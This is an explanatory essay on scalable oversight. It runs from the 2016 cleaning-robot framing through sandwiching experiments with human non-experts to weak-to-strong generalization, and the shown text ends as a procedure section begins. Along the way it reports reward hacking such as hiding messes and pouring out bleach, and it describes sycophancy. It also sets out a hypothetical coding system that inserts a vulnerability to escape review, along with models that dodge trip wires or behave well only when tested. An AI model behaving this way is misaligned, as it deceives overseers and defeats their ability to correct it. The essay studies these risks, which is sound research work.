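# Scalable oversight from Concrete Problems in AI Safety to sandwiching and weak-to-strong experiments

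## The oversight problem as stated in 2016, and how the statement changed

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising an AI system when evaluating its output well takes more time or resources than the supervisor has, or is beyond the supervisor's ability. It matters because most methods for shaping an AI system's behavior depend on somebody judging what the system does, and training reinforces the wrong behavior if those judgments are wrong. Researchers usually trace the term to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), which imagined a supervisor who could tell good work from bad but could not check very often. By 2022, researchers also used the term for supervising systems that may be better at the work than their supervisors. The change matters for experiments because the later problem, unlike the 2016 one, does not come with a way to check the answers.

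### Reward, feedback and ground truth

An AI model is, in practice, a very large set of adjustable numbers, and training adjusts them until the model does better by some measure. In reinforcement learning, that measure is a reward. The system being trained (the agent) acts in an environment and receives a score for what it did, and the training procedure makes high-scoring actions more likely. One attempt at the task from start to finish is called an episode. In a video game, the reward can be the points on the screen. Tidying an office produces no such points, so a person has to score the work or write a formula for scoring it.

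Developers build language models in stages. They first train a model to predict text, and then fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller, more targeted set of examples, such as good answers written by people. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Google DeepMind's account of its safety research, point out that such demonstrations are fairly expensive to produce and don't show how one answer compares with another. Developers therefore use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which human raters compare the model's answers, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict their preferences, and its predictions serve as the reward. The reward model scores many outputs that no rater sees, so RLHF already extends human judgment well beyond the answers people have compared.

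The overseer judges the work and can be a person, a model, or a procedure that combines them. In an oversight experiment, the researchers withhold the ground truth, meaning the correct answers, from the overseer and use it only to score the result.

### The cleaning robot and its oversight budget

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) set out five research problems about accidents, which they defined as unintended and harmful behavior caused by poor design of a machine learning system. They sorted the problems by where the design goes wrong. Sometimes the designer writes down the wrong objective. A robot rewarded only for moving a box may knock over a vase on the way, and a robot rewarded for seeing no mess may close its eyes. The second is an example of reward hacking, which means scoring well on the training signal without doing what the signal was meant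 to measure. In other cases the objective is right but the learning process causes the harm, as when a robot experiments with a wet mop and an electrical outlet. They used the term scalable oversight for cases in which the designer knows the correct objective, or at least has some method of evaluating it, but cannot practically use that method often.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" uses the running example of a robot that cleans an office. The robot should throw away a stray candy wrapper but put aside a stray cellphone. It could check by asking people whether they have lost anything, but it can ask only occasionally. The designer wants to know how happy the user would be after spending a few hours inspecting the result in detail. Nobody can spend those hours on every training example, so training has to use signals that are quicker to check, such as whether the user looks happy on entering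 the room or whether there is visible dirt on the floor. These signals only imperfectly track what the designer cares about, which makes the other safety problems worse. For example, a check for dirt would miss a broken vase that a long inspection would count against the robot.

Suppose the robot needs 10,000 practice cleanings, and a proper inspection takes two hours. Inspecting every cleaning would take 20,000 hours, about ten years of full-time work for one person. Inspecting 1% of them would take 200 hours, about five weeks. If the user can answer "is the room clean?" in ten seconds, asking it after all 10,000 cleanings would add about 28 hours. The oversight problem in its 2016 form is how to use those 228 hours so that the robot learns nearly as well as it would have from the full 20,000.

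Amodei and colleagues proposed to study this as *semi-supervised reinforcement learning*. The agent sees its reward on only a small fraction of episodes, or of moments within an episode, but is judged on its performance over all of them. The experimenter can choose the visible episodes at random or let the agent request rewards where they would be most informative. Amodei and colleagues found this second, "active" version more interesting. The baseline is to ignore the unlabelled episodes and run an ordinary algorithm on the rest. In the office example, the agent would learn to clean from only the 100 inspected attempts, which will be slow. To improve on this baseline, it has to learn from the uninspected attempts as well.

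The robot can still learn from cleanings that nobody inspected, mainly through proxies. It can learn which easily obtained signals predict the detailed evaluation, and under what conditions. For example, it might discover that the user's quick answer is a good guide to the detailed inspection, and later that visible dirt is a rougher guide but takes even less effort to check. The designer could train a model to predict the reward and give less weight to uncertain predictions. The agent could also pick out unusual events and ask for the reward on those. Uninspected episodes also show how the environment responds to actions, which the agent can learn without any reward.

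Amodei and colleagues mentioned two approaches outside this framework. In distant supervision, people provide aggregate statistics about the agent's decisions, or rough rules that each generate many unreliable labels. In hierarchical reinforcement learning, a top-level agent makes a few abstract decisions over long periods and delegates the details to sub-agents, which it rewards itself. The scarce human reward then only has to train the top-level agent. They add in a footnote that the sub-agents' actions may not serve the top-level agent's goals, just as the top-level agent's actions may not serve people's goals.

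Concrete Problems in AI Safety first proposed a deliberately easy test. An agent would practice a standard control task, such as balancing a pole on a moving cart, but see its reward on only a random 10% of episodes. Its learning speed would then be compared with that of an agent that saw the reward every time. The paper expected the first agent to learn nearly as quickly, because the reward is so simple. Since the experimenter has the reward for every episode and merely hides 90% of them, it is easy to measure how much the missing oversight slows learning. Atari games would come next. An agent might learn to play from the score display plus a handful of direct reward requests, for instance on the frames where an enemy ship blows up. In a harder variant, the agent could tamper with the displayed score without changing the real one. After that would come real tasks with human evaluators, perhaps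 in robot locomotion.

### Why hiding the mess fails

The 2016 statement of the problem depends on what Amodei and colleagues called a "reliable but sparse" measure of approval, meaning that inspections are rare but give the right answer.

Suppose a robot sweeps the mess under the rug. The floor shows no dirt and the user looks pleased, so both easily observed signals are good. But the two-hour inspection includes lifting the rug, so the real reward for that cleaning is low. Because the agent's performance is measured by the real reward over all cleanings, hiding the mess gains it nothing and makes the user's reaction useless as evidence of that reward. Training therefore discourages the trick. Amodei and colleagues suggested that this kind of set-up may also encourage the agent to be transparent, because an agent that gets credit only for true approval benefits from any easily obtained hint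 about whether the user would approve.

Occasional inspections are good at catching common tricks but poor at catching rare ones. If the robot hides a mess in 3% of its cleanings, 100 randomly chosen inspections will miss every instance only about one time in twenty. If it hides a mess in one cleaning out of a thousand, they will miss every instance about nine times in ten. More inspections, or better-aimed ones, would help with that, but two other problems are harder to fix this way. The inspected cleanings have to resemble the uninspected ones, and they won't if the robot can tell when an inspection is coming. The inspector also has to look under the rug. Otherwise, a hidden mess gets full marks every time, and more inspections train the robot more thoroughly to hide messes.

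### Honest error, pressure on the overseer, and scheming

An overseer can fail in quite different ways, and the differences decide what a given experiment can show.

*Honest error* is a mistake that has nothing to do with the system's training. An inspector who is tired or working in bad light might miss one stain in twenty. Random mistakes like these tend to average out as labels accumulate, but systematic ones do not. Shah and colleagues list several human biases that probably affect raters, such as favoring whatever came first or last, and assuming that longer is better when the content is hard to assess.

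*Pressure on the overseer* arises because training rewards whatever the overseer approves, even by mistake. If the inspector never looks behind the radiator, a robot that happens to push some dust there finishes sooner and gets the same score, so training makes the behavior more likely. This can happen without the robot intending to deceive anyone or knowing that an inspector exists. The inspector's error rate on an ordinary sample of cleanings is therefore a poor guide to the error rate after training, because training moves the robot toward the cases the inspector gets wrong. Similarly, if people rating a language model's answers favor long ones, the reward model learns that preference and RLHF then exploits it. Shah and colleagues also cite an experiment on sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. When users said whether they liked an argument, the model's assessment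 of it agreed with them 80% of the time. The pressure should grow as the work gets harder to judge. According to *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), human evaluators need help from AI because feedback may reward behavior that only looks good once a system's abilities exceed the rater's ability to evaluate it.

*Scheming* means that a model deliberately misleads its overseers in pursuit of its own goals. Shah and colleagues describe a closely related case, which they call "deceptive alignment". In their example, a coding system earns reward for each change that its developers deploy, and it learns to take shortcuts where the human reviewers are unlikely to notice. Up to this point, the example involves only pressure. Then the developers, satisfied with the system's record, give it more permissions and less review, and it inserts a vulnerability that lets it deploy code without oversight. The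 example shows how pressure might develop into scheming, but whether training produces systems with such long-range goals was an open question when Shah and colleagues wrote. They rated that step "very unlikely to plausible" and had seen no instance of it.

Collecting more labels corrects random honest errors, but it doesn't reduce the pressure to exploit a blind spot that every label shares. If a system is scheming, even a good test may mislead, since the system may behave well because it recognizes the test.

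The 2016 paper covers these three failures unevenly. It hardly discusses honest error by the overseer, because it assumes that full inspection is reliable and that only the easily obtained signals contain errors. It discusses pressure at length, mostly as reward hacking. In one example, a robot rewarded according to how much cleaning fluid it uses pours bleach down the drain. Amodei and colleagues describe a learning system as having an adversarial relationship with its reward function, and they warn that where a human is part of the reward process, the agent has an incentive to coerce or harm that person. Scheming gets little more than a sentence, in a passage about "trip wires", vulnerabilities that designers introduce deliberately to catch an agent that exploits them. A sufficiently capable agent might recognize the trip wire, avoid it, and go on doing less obvious harm. Even this agent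 seeks reward, though, and has no separate goal of its own. Amodei and colleagues had also decided not to argue from extreme scenarios about superintelligent machines, which they thought led to imprecise speculation. Most of the ideas in the later debate were therefore present in 2016, but they were not part of the oversight problem because the paper assumed that full inspection was reliable.

### From a costly check to an impossible one

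Concern about overseers who cannot understand what they oversee is as old as concern about the cost of oversight. Taylor and colleagues (2016), at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, asked how to train reinforcement learners to take actions that intelligent overseers could meaningfully assess. Paul Christiano, who co-wrote *Concrete Problems*, seems to have had both concerns in mind. A Future of Life Institute profile presented his work on semi-supervised learning as part of a larger aim of measuring how well machines do what people want, even as the machines surpass human intelligence.

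Three proposals from 2018 gave priority to the second concern. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed that two AI agents argue against each other in front of a human judge. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposed *iterated amplification*, which builds a training signal for a hard problem by combining solutions to easier subproblems. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike and colleagues, 2018) proposed *recursive reward modeling*, in which people train agents on simpler tasks and then use those agents to help train others on harder ones.

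Irving and colleagues explained the new problem by sorting tasks into three levels of difficulty. People can demonstrate some tasks, like picking up a block. Other tasks they cannot perform but can still judge, like a simulated robot doing a backflip. At the third level they can do neither, because the behavior is too hard to understand or the flaw in an answer is too subtle to spot. They gave the example of a Go move by AlphaZero, the game-playing program, which nobody can judge without being roughly as strong as AlphaZero. The expense of human time, which had been the main problem two years earlier, now appeared in a list of complications to deal with later. To reduce it, they proposed training models to predict the human verdict and letting those models judge most of the debates.

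*Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021), a practical guide, shows the meaning of "scalable oversight" changing. Its discussion begins with designers' limited resources and semi-supervised learning, much as *Concrete Problems* did in 2016. For artificial general intelligence, however, it treats the issue as safety rather than data efficiency or human effort, because people may at some point be unable to tell whether the system is serving or deceiving them.

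*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) gave the definition that has largely stuck, which is supervising systems that "potentially outperform us on most skills relevant to the task at hand". Bowman and colleagues wanted supervision that stays effective beyond broadly human-level performance, including where models know things that people do not, or "are acting intentionally to mislead us". This last condition made scheming part of the oversight problem. They cited the 2016 paper for their definition, and others have done the same. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) cites both papers for the aim of helping "a less capable evaluator to oversee a more capable model". The evaluator in the 2016 paper's oversight section, however, is competent but short of time. By 2025, some researchers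 defined scalable oversight entirely by relative strength. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels and colleagues, 2025) defines it as the process by which weaker AI systems supervise stronger ones.

### What the new wording gained and lost

The later definition covers cases that the earlier one cannot. A novice cannot correctly judge AlphaZero's move, however large the oversight budget, and semi-supervised learning needs some correct verdicts to extrapolate from. The later definition also makes the overseer's competence a subject of research, whereas the 2016 statement took it for granted. This is an improvement because honest error and pressure both begin with the overseer's mistakes.

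The newer statement tends to obscure how much human labor oversight takes. Buck Shlegeris, a co-author of the amplification proposal, made this complaint in *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem* (2024). People usually motivate scalable oversight with an extremely powerful AI whose actions have properties no human could understand. Shlegeris thinks the more central case is an AI that takes a great many actions, each of which a human would eventually understand given enough time, but the time required is prohibitive. An oversight technique should then provide better oversight for a given amount of human labor. He grants that the distinction vanishes for sufficiently subtle actions, since needing far too much labor to oversee an action is no different in practice from being unable to oversee it. But he expects much of the danger to come from early systems that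 are not much smarter than people. He thought it implausible that a dangerous action by such a system would survive scrutiny if the project spent its whole budget examining that action, but very plausible that it would survive the scrutiny it actually gets.

A company might have coding agents that make a million changes a year and a budget for 50,000 hours of review, which allows three minutes per change. That is too short to find a flaw that takes an engineer an afternoon to find, even if the engineer is fully able to understand it. Training against three-minute reviews makes this worse, because it favors flaws that take longer than that to find. Shlegeris also distinguishes having too few labels from getting them too late, since an agent loses efficiency while it waits for approval of a risky action.

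His argument seems right for most of the work that AI systems do now, and some researchers still use the cost reading. *READY or Not* (2026), on the deployment of AI agents in companies, credits the scalable-oversight literature with the idea that supervision is a costly resource with a budget. In practice, both readings often apply to the same case. Shah and colleagues give the example of an AI that drafts legal contracts several thousand pages long. Expert lawyers could check one, but so slowly that even a single label would be prohibitively expensive. A second AI that points to a few suspicious lines would make the check feasible.

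Help of that kind raises a difficulty that the 2016 inspector did not. The forum post *Quick thoughts on “scalable oversight” / “super-human feedback” research* calls it a chicken-and-egg problem because the argument that a system is safe depends on the safety of the assistant that helped judge it, and nobody has yet shown how to build a safe assistant. The post also disputes what it takes to be the default view among researchers, that the number of human labels is no longer a worry. It predicts that all the available human labor will be insufficient to make systems robustly safe, even on tasks that people can judge unaided.

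The most serious loss is a true evaluation that someone can carry out. In the 2016 example, the user could spend a few hours inspecting the office whenever the cleaning looked suspicious. Shah and colleagues, who call their version of the problem "amplified oversight", aim for feedback as good as a human would give if they understood all of the system's reasons and had unlimited ability to reflect. This ideal plays the same role as the inspection, but nobody can carry it out, so nobody can directly check whether an oversight method has come close to it. Researchers who want to measure progress have to get ground truth from somewhere else. Bowman and colleagues used questions with known answers in an early version of sandwiching, where a model has more relevant knowledge than the people supervising it but less than the experts who could mark the result.

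## The case for sandwiching experiments

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, proposed sandwiching in 2021. No AI system was then better than people at everything, but some language models could already answer questions on some subjects better than some people could. Cotra argued that researchers could have these less knowledgeable people practice supervising the models while experts could still check the results. A year later, Bowman and colleagues tried a simplified version and found that people with an unreliable AI assistant answered hard questions better than either did alone. Experts have since lost their lead over the best models on many tasks, which makes such experiments harder to set up.

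### Practicing on models that know more than some people

Cotra's main example was medical advice from GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020. GPT-3's training text contained far more about symptoms and remedies than the people who answer health questions on Reddit are likely to know, and its responses to certain prompts suggested that it could use this material. But when someone simply asked it a health question, it tended to continue the text as a random internet user might, so its advice was worse than it could have been. Cotra asked how people who understand less about illness than the model could get its best advice, and how they could tell whether they had got it.

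Cotra called a model "narrowly superhuman" if it had the potential to outperform some chosen group of people at a particular task. This is a low bar, since the group can be ordinary crowd workers. Ability alone did not make a model useful for practice, though. She was interested in "fuzzy" tasks, such as giving advice or summarizing research. Nobody can write down an adequate scoring rule for these, so the training signal has to come from human judgment. In Go, by contrast, people may be unable to judge a strong program's moves, but the rules determine who has won, so training on wins and losses was enough to bring out AlphaGo Zero's full ability.

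Cotra argued that, in the long run, people will probably need to supervise models that are more capable than almost everyone in almost every domain. Researchers can't practice that yet, but they can practice having particular people supervise a model that is more capable than they are in a particular way. Engineers usually make progress by building prototypes and improving them, and Cotra wanted AI safety research to work more like this. She expected such experiments to produce practical knowledge about how to choose and train human judges, phrase questions for them, and combine their answers. She also hoped that researchers would run into the serious problems early, in models too weak to do catastrophic harm.

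*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that research on scalable oversight has made progress in limited scenarios, but that there is no documented case of a leading AI company using a scalable oversight protocol in production.

### Cotra's recipe and the later criteria

The closest existing work in 2021 was an OpenAI project that used human feedback to train a model to summarize Reddit posts. The model's summaries were better than those the posters had written, so it had surpassed what they could demonstrate, but not really what the human raters could judge. Cotra's recipe was meant to take that next step. Researchers first train a model with demonstrations and feedback from experts, which shows how well it can do under good supervision. They then look for a procedure that lets less capable people train a model to the same standard without the experts.

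In one of her examples, software engineers train a model to write short functions that solve simple puzzles, and people who cannot program then have to match the result. In another, people fluent in both English and French train a translation model, and people who are fluent in one of the languages but barely know the other, or have only a dictionary for it, then have to do the same.

The translation example shows why this is difficult. An English speaker who knows no French can tell whether a translation reads well, but not whether it is accurate. A model trained only on that speaker's ratings would learn to write fluent English but could drop a "not" without penalty. Cotra expected a solution to combine several kinds of help. Researchers might train other models to explain technical terms or fetch relevant sources, divide the problem among many people, or get the model to justify its output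 in terms its supervisors understand. They would also have to train the supervisors and separate the supervisors' good judgments from their mistakes.

For Cotra, a project counted less the more obvious its training signal was. Making the model larger did not count, because the aim was to bring out abilities that an existing model already had. Projects without human feedback probably did not count either. She thought most work on self-driving cars was excluded for this reason, because it relied on labelled images and simple measures such as the distance to other cars. She also wanted the resulting models to be useful, because a task of no practical value was unlikely to pose a hard enough problem.

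Cotra acknowledged that this last requirement makes sandwiching look a lot like product development. She replied that a company that needed a good coding model would hire the best programmers it could find to supervise it, while a sandwiching project deliberately gives up the best available supervisors. A sandwiching project also looks for methods that would work in other subjects and on much larger models, whereas a company would accept a shortcut that worked for one product. She conceded that her projects were not designed to expose a model that behaves well only under supervision.

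Another researcher later set out four criteria for a good sandwiching project and applied them to a possible example. A model would answer questions about a long document, while each of the people training it could see only snippets of about 200 tokens, or roughly 150 words. The first criterion is a trustworthy measure of success, and the example scored five out of five because people who read the whole document could check the answers. The model must also be capable of outperforming its supervisors. The example scored three on this criterion because the model's advantage came only from an artificial restriction on what people could read.

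The next criterion is that ordinary training should leave room for improvement, and the example scored only two. Ideally, the ordinary method falls short because it trains the model toward the wrong objective rather than because the model lacks the ability. If a model translates badly because it doesn't know French, better supervision will not help much. In the document example, using a larger model would be one of the best ways to improve performance, so a gain might be weak evidence of better oversight. The last criterion is having a simple plan that could plausibly work. The example scored four for a plan to train one model to pick out the passage that best supports an answer and another to check whether it does.

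### Three parties and two loops

Bowman and colleagues turned Cotra's recipe into a protocol with three parties. The non-experts understand the task and try to do it well, but lack some skill or knowledge it requires. The model has most of the required skill and knowledge but does not reliably use it. The experts can evaluate the work properly, but they take no part until the non-experts have finished, and the non-experts may not consult them or anything they have written before then.

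The protocol also depends on a distinction between capability and alignment. Bowman and colleagues count a model as capable of a task if a modest intervention, such as fine-tuning on a moderate amount of good data, would make it perform well. They count it as misaligned if it is capable but performs poorly when someone simply asks it to do the task. GPT-3's poor health advice would count as misalignment, since the definition doesn't require any intention to mislead.

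The work proceeds in two loops. In the inner loop, the non-experts adjust their approach until they are convinced they have gotten good performance from the model. The experts then compare the result with what the model achieves under their own careful supervision. In the outer loop, the researchers use that comparison to revise the oversight method, and the non-experts start again.

Suppose people without medical training accept only the health advice that a model gives consistently across many differently worded prompts. After a week they are satisfied, and doctors then find that one answer in twenty is dangerous. The researchers can change the method and try again, perhaps several times. But if the method becomes reliable only after ten rounds of doctors' corrections, nobody yet knows whether it would work in a field where no experts can correct it. This feedback from experts, called the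 outer loop, would not be available for a system that exceeds every expert. The goal is therefore a method that succeeds on the first attempt without such feedback, across many tasks and with increasingly capable models.

### The experiment

Bowman and colleagues ran a relaxed version of the protocol, because they wanted to show that suitable tasks existed and that people could benefit from a model's help on them. Participants could talk to the model but not retrain it or inspect its workings, and an answer key replaced the experts. Bowman and colleagues thought that success through conversation alone would be nearly as informative as success in the full protocol, because good answers from a person and a model together could later serve as training data. But because participants could not retrain the model, training never rewarded it for exploiting their mistakes.

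The model was a dialog assistant with 52 billion parameters, which Anthropic had trained with human feedback to be helpful. The first task used MMLU, which consists of multiple-choice questions drawn largely from practice tests at high-school, university and professional level. The second used QuALITY, which consists of questions about short stories of roughly 5,000 words. Participants had five minutes for a story that normally takes 15 to 30 minutes to read, but the assistant had the whole text, so they could ask it where to look.

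MMLU and QuALITY recreate different versions of the oversight problem. On MMLU, the participants mostly lacked knowledge, and more time would not have helped them much. Any educated adult could have found the answers on QuALITY with enough time, as in the 2016 cleaning robot example.

Surge AI, a data-labelling company, recruited five people for each task. Each person answered 100 questions with the assistant and then a different 100 without it, and stated their confidence in every answer. They could reset the conversation to check whether the assistant would repeat a claim without its earlier replies. Bowman and colleagues excluded the best performer in each group. Unaided, that person scored 84% on MMLU, while the others averaged 57%. On QuALITY, the equivalent scores were 89% and 49%. Both excluded participants also beat the model's best result, so they were not supervising an assistant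 more knowledgeable than themselves.

| | MMLU | QuALITY (five minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57% | 49% |
| Best result from the model alone | 66% | 67% |
| People with the model | 75% | 77% |
| Combined vote of people with the model | 78% | 86% |
| Experts | 90% | 94% |

When asked directly, the model alone scored 57% on MMLU and 59% on QuALITY. It did best when it wrote out its reasoning 20 times and the attempt that a reward model rated highest was used. People using the model as an assistant beat its best score by about ten points on both tasks, closing roughly 40% of the gap between the model's best score and the experts' score. With only 100 questions per condition, chance could shift a score by several points, but it is unlikely to explain a similar gain on two very different tasks.

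In the expert row, the 90% for MMLU is the benchmark creators' estimate of what a group of specialists would achieve, and nobody measured it in this experiment. The 94% for QuALITY comes from people who read the stories without a time limit.

Participants worked out tactics as they went. On MMLU, they learned to trust the assistant on isolated facts and to distrust its arithmetic and long chains of reasoning. Many asked for definitions before an answer, or presented each option as a separate true-or-false question and reset the conversation in between. On QuALITY, they asked for quotations and then searched the story for them. This let them check the assistant's claims independently, which MMLU participants could do only if they already knew something about the subject.

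That difference may explain why the average gap between people's stated confidence and their actual accuracy fell from 17 points to 7 on QuALITY when they had the assistant, but rose from 6 to 12 on MMLU.

The most worrying result is that the group was nearly certain of most of its wrong answers. On MMLU, the combined vote reached the maximum confidence of 99% on 84 of the 100 questions, and 81% of those answers were correct. On QuALITY, it reached the maximum on 89 questions, and 88% were correct. About 16 of the group's 22 errors on MMLU, and 11 of its 14 on QuALITY, were therefore made at maximum confidence. This is partly because the voting method multiplied the participants' probabilities as if they had reached their answers independently, when they had all consulted the same assistant. Still, anyone who checked only the less confident answers would have missed most of the errors.

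### What the 2022 result leaves open

Bowman and colleagues listed six reasons not to treat conversation with a model as a satisfactory oversight method. The most important is that participants saw the correct answer after each question. This was a deliberate compromise to encourage them to try different tactics. It doesn't seem to have taught them much about the subjects, since their accuracy improved by only 0.7% on average between the first and second halves of the work. But it removed one of the central difficulties of oversight, deciding without an answer key whether a method is reliable enough to use. The experiment therefore did not test the protocol's main goal of succeeding on the first attempt.

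The confident errors were another of the six, because they rule out using the method where mistakes would do serious harm. Because of the two relaxations, the result also applies only to unambiguous multiple-choice questions and a model that did not change. Such questions are common on the web, so the assistant probably had some direct training on the task, whereas oversight will matter most when a model does something quite different from what it was trained to do. Asking questions also elicits only what the model readily states, and other methods might extract more information from it. Finally, excluding the two strongest participants made it harder to observe cases where the assistant did not help.

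Later work raised further doubt about how much the participants had supervised the model. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reanalyzed the MMLU conversations and found that correct answers came after fewer messages than wrong ones, an average of 4.5 against 5.6. In a second dataset from the same researchers, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues suggested that people may have answered on their own when they knew the answer and otherwise accepted the model's.

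A person can score much higher with a model's help without catching any of its mistakes. Suppose they know the answers to 43% of four-option questions and guess on the rest, which gives a score of 57%. If, instead of guessing, they accept the answers of a model that is right 57% of the time, their score rises to 75%. These scores almost exactly match the MMLU results. The calculation assumes that the model does as well on the questions the person cannot answer as on the others, which is generous, since some questions are hard for everyone. The message counts don't settle whether this happened either, because harder questions would also produce longer conversations. On QuALITY, where participants could check the text, the pattern did not appear.

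Recchia and colleagues then ran a study on subjects that participants were unlikely to know much about. They gave 192 people two-option questions on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, a constructed language. Participants received the tactics that had seemed useful in 2022. Their scores rose from 55% before consulting the model to 71% with its help, but the model's direct answers were right 75% of the time. In a second study, 106 freelancers read a model's answer and then spent about 20 minutes per question researching online. They also scored slightly below the model's 75%, and their research made them more confident in the model's answer even when that answer was wrong.

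These studies suggest that the 2022 result depended on people knowing things the model didn't, an advantage that shrinks as models acquire more of what people know. They do not overturn that result, because their questions and participants were different.

### When experts no longer outperform the model

The same trend threatens the experts' place in the protocol. In 2022, the assistant's best MMLU score was 24 points below the expert estimate. In December 2023, Google announced that its Gemini Ultra model had scored 90.0%, level with that estimate. On QuALITY, a model only has to read as well as a careful adult with enough time, and the five-minute limit never applied to the model. Neither task now offers a clear case in which a leading model is less capable than the people marking its answers.

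Harder material has not kept experts ahead of models for long. In *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) assembled long solutions to problems in medicine, mathematics, science, programming, law and Lojban, with experts' notes on the errors, and asked models to find those errors. On a set of difficult medical exam questions, the best model correctly described the error in 80% of flawed solutions, while a single clinician managed 34%. Several clinicians working together might have done better. Across most of the datasets, the leading models performed at or above the experts' level. Lojban was an exception, though OpenAI's o3 matched the experts there too.

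One of their programming tests shows that the expert check can also fail when experts disagree too much for a model to fall clearly short of them. The test used arguments that reach the right verdict on a piece of code but give the wrong reasons. The best model's explanation of the flaw agreed with the reference explanation in 40% of cases, while another human expert's agreed in only 26%.

Stored annotations like these are one way to replace the live expert. Experts can take their time, several can review the same solution, and researchers can reuse the annotations with each new model. Because the annotations identify the error, researchers can also check whether an overseer rejected a solution for the right reason. But the annotations cover only problems that experts have already solved.

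Some questions are too broad for any single expert. Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, proposed asking specialists only to rule out answers in their own field. A cardiologist may not know what is wrong with a patient but can say that it isn't a heart condition. Suppose each question has four options and a randomly chosen specialist has ruled out one of the three wrong ones. A model will pick the excluded option in about a third of its wrong answers and in none of its correct ones. Its error rate is therefore about three times the rate at which it picks excluded options, so if it picks them on 10% of questions, its accuracy is about 70%. In general, if there are *K* options and the model picks the excluded one on a share *r* of questions, its accuracy is about 1 − (*K* − 1)*r*.

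Exclusions carry less information than ordinary correct answers, so at 70% accuracy with four options, researchers need nearly four times as many of them for an equally precise estimate. The method estimates accuracy across many questions and cannot be used to tell whether a particular answer is right. If every specialist considered every option, together they would find the correct answer, so the method applies where expertise is divided among people, not where nobody has it.

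Zhou, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight*, replaced the expert's knowledge with a hidden statement of what a user wants. They used a language model to write detailed requirements for 37 websites, based on real sites. A simulated non-expert began with a short request, such as a recipe-sharing platform, and an AI system asked a structured series of simple questions before writing its own requirements. Another model scored the result by how many of the hidden requirements it met. Compared with ordinary conversation, these questions raised the score from 0.50 to 0.67 with GPT-5 as the system under supervision, from 0.36 to 0.55 with Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 0.57 to 0.62 with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

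This kind of test can remain useful as models improve, because even a very knowledgeable system has to find out what a particular person wants. It is also easier for the overseer, who has to recognize their own preferences but doesn't have to notice that a confident claim is false. In the main results, the "non-expert" was a model that had the full requirements and was told to play somebody less knowledgeable. Zhou and colleagues compared the simulation with real users' behavior and had people score some of the finished websites, but they did not have an expert supervise the model for comparison, which Cotra's recipe would require.

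Researchers can also restore the gap between the overseer and the model it oversees by using a weaker model as the overseer. Recchia and colleagues found several tasks in their collection on which Meta's Llama 3.3 70B did clearly worse than a second model, which did worse than the experts or the best model. Llama could then supervise the second model, with the experts' notes as ground truth. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) similarly has a weaker model judge a stronger model's answers, with or without a debate to help it.

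## The case for weak-to-strong experiments

Sam Bowman, first author of the 2022 sandwiching experiment, found that even a simple design took several weeks to set up with human participants, and that each question required tens of minutes of a participant's concentration. While he was preparing his experiments, people kept asking him whether a weaker language model could take the non-expert's place. He called this *artificial sandwiching* and thought it could cut the time needed to try out a new idea to a few hours.

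Bowman thought that a model could stand in for a person if it couldn't solve the task alone but was good enough to make a real attempt at the person's role. In one of his examples, a small dialog model judges a debate between two larger models about an exam question. In another, a model that can read only short passages questions a model that can read the whole document. He expected that a good share of worthwhile sandwiching experiments could first be tried with models in this way, though he found it hard to say which ones. He still gave priority to experiments with people, because most plausible oversight processes will involve people at some point and researchers had little practice working with them.

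He mainly doubted that the weaker model would have anything to oversee. If two models differ only in ability, the weaker one does best by accepting the stronger one's answer. A debate avoids this problem when one debater is told to defend a wrong answer. In other designs, the researchers might have to make the stronger model unreliable on purpose. One reader replied that the interesting part of sandwiching is conveying the overseer's wishes to the more capable system, and suggested giving the weaker model a goal that the stronger one would have to learn from it. Zhou and colleagues' test with hidden website requirements later used a similar design.

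### Drawing out what the model already knows

In December 2023, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI published *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, which ran the experiment without human participants or conversation. They had a small model label examples, then trained a much larger model on those labels. Although the labels contained many mistakes, the large model was almost always more accurate than the small one after training.

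The team worried about using RLHF on work that raters can no longer judge, such as a million lines of complicated code. Developers could still train a model on raters' judgments of simpler code, but they wouldn't know how it would behave on code the raters couldn't judge.

Burns and colleagues saw reason for optimism because a model that can write complicated code probably also represents internally whether the code does what the user asked. If so, the supervisor's labels only have to draw out, or elicit, a judgment the model can already make, rather than teach it to tell good code from bad. Labels with many errors might be enough to elicit it.

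Suppose someone who knows a little French marks 1,000 translations as accurate or inaccurate, and 700 of the marks are right. A model fluent in French could learn from these marks to report whether a translation is accurate, which would match 700 of them, or to predict how this person would mark it, which might match all 1,000. Training rewards agreement with the marks, so with enough training the model should learn to predict them. But it already distinguishes accurate translations from inaccurate ones, and it may not yet have a representation of the gaps in this person's vocabulary. A short period of training may therefore teach it to report accuracy instead.

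Researchers can easily test whether this happens, because they can use any pair of models and any task with known answers. They need no human participants, so they can repeat experiments many times and see how the results change as the models grow. The gap between supervisor and student can also be much wider than in sandwiching. In Bowman and colleagues' experiment, the assistant's best MMLU score was only nine points above that of the people using it. Burns and colleagues wanted something more like a third-grader supervising a twelfth-grader, and their largest model used about ten million times as much training compute as their smallest supervisors.

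They presented this as an alternative to improving the supervisor. Ansh's forum post *Scalable Oversight and Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, published soon afterwards, described the two as separate approaches to the same problem. Debate and AI assistance are meant to make the overseer stronger than the system it oversees, while weak-to-strong methods are meant to make the system learn the right thing despite a weak overseer. Ansh argued that researchers should combine them freely and test both with sandwiching experiments.

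### The procedure and its measure

Suppose the task is to decide whether a proposed answer to a science question is correct. The experiment has four steps.

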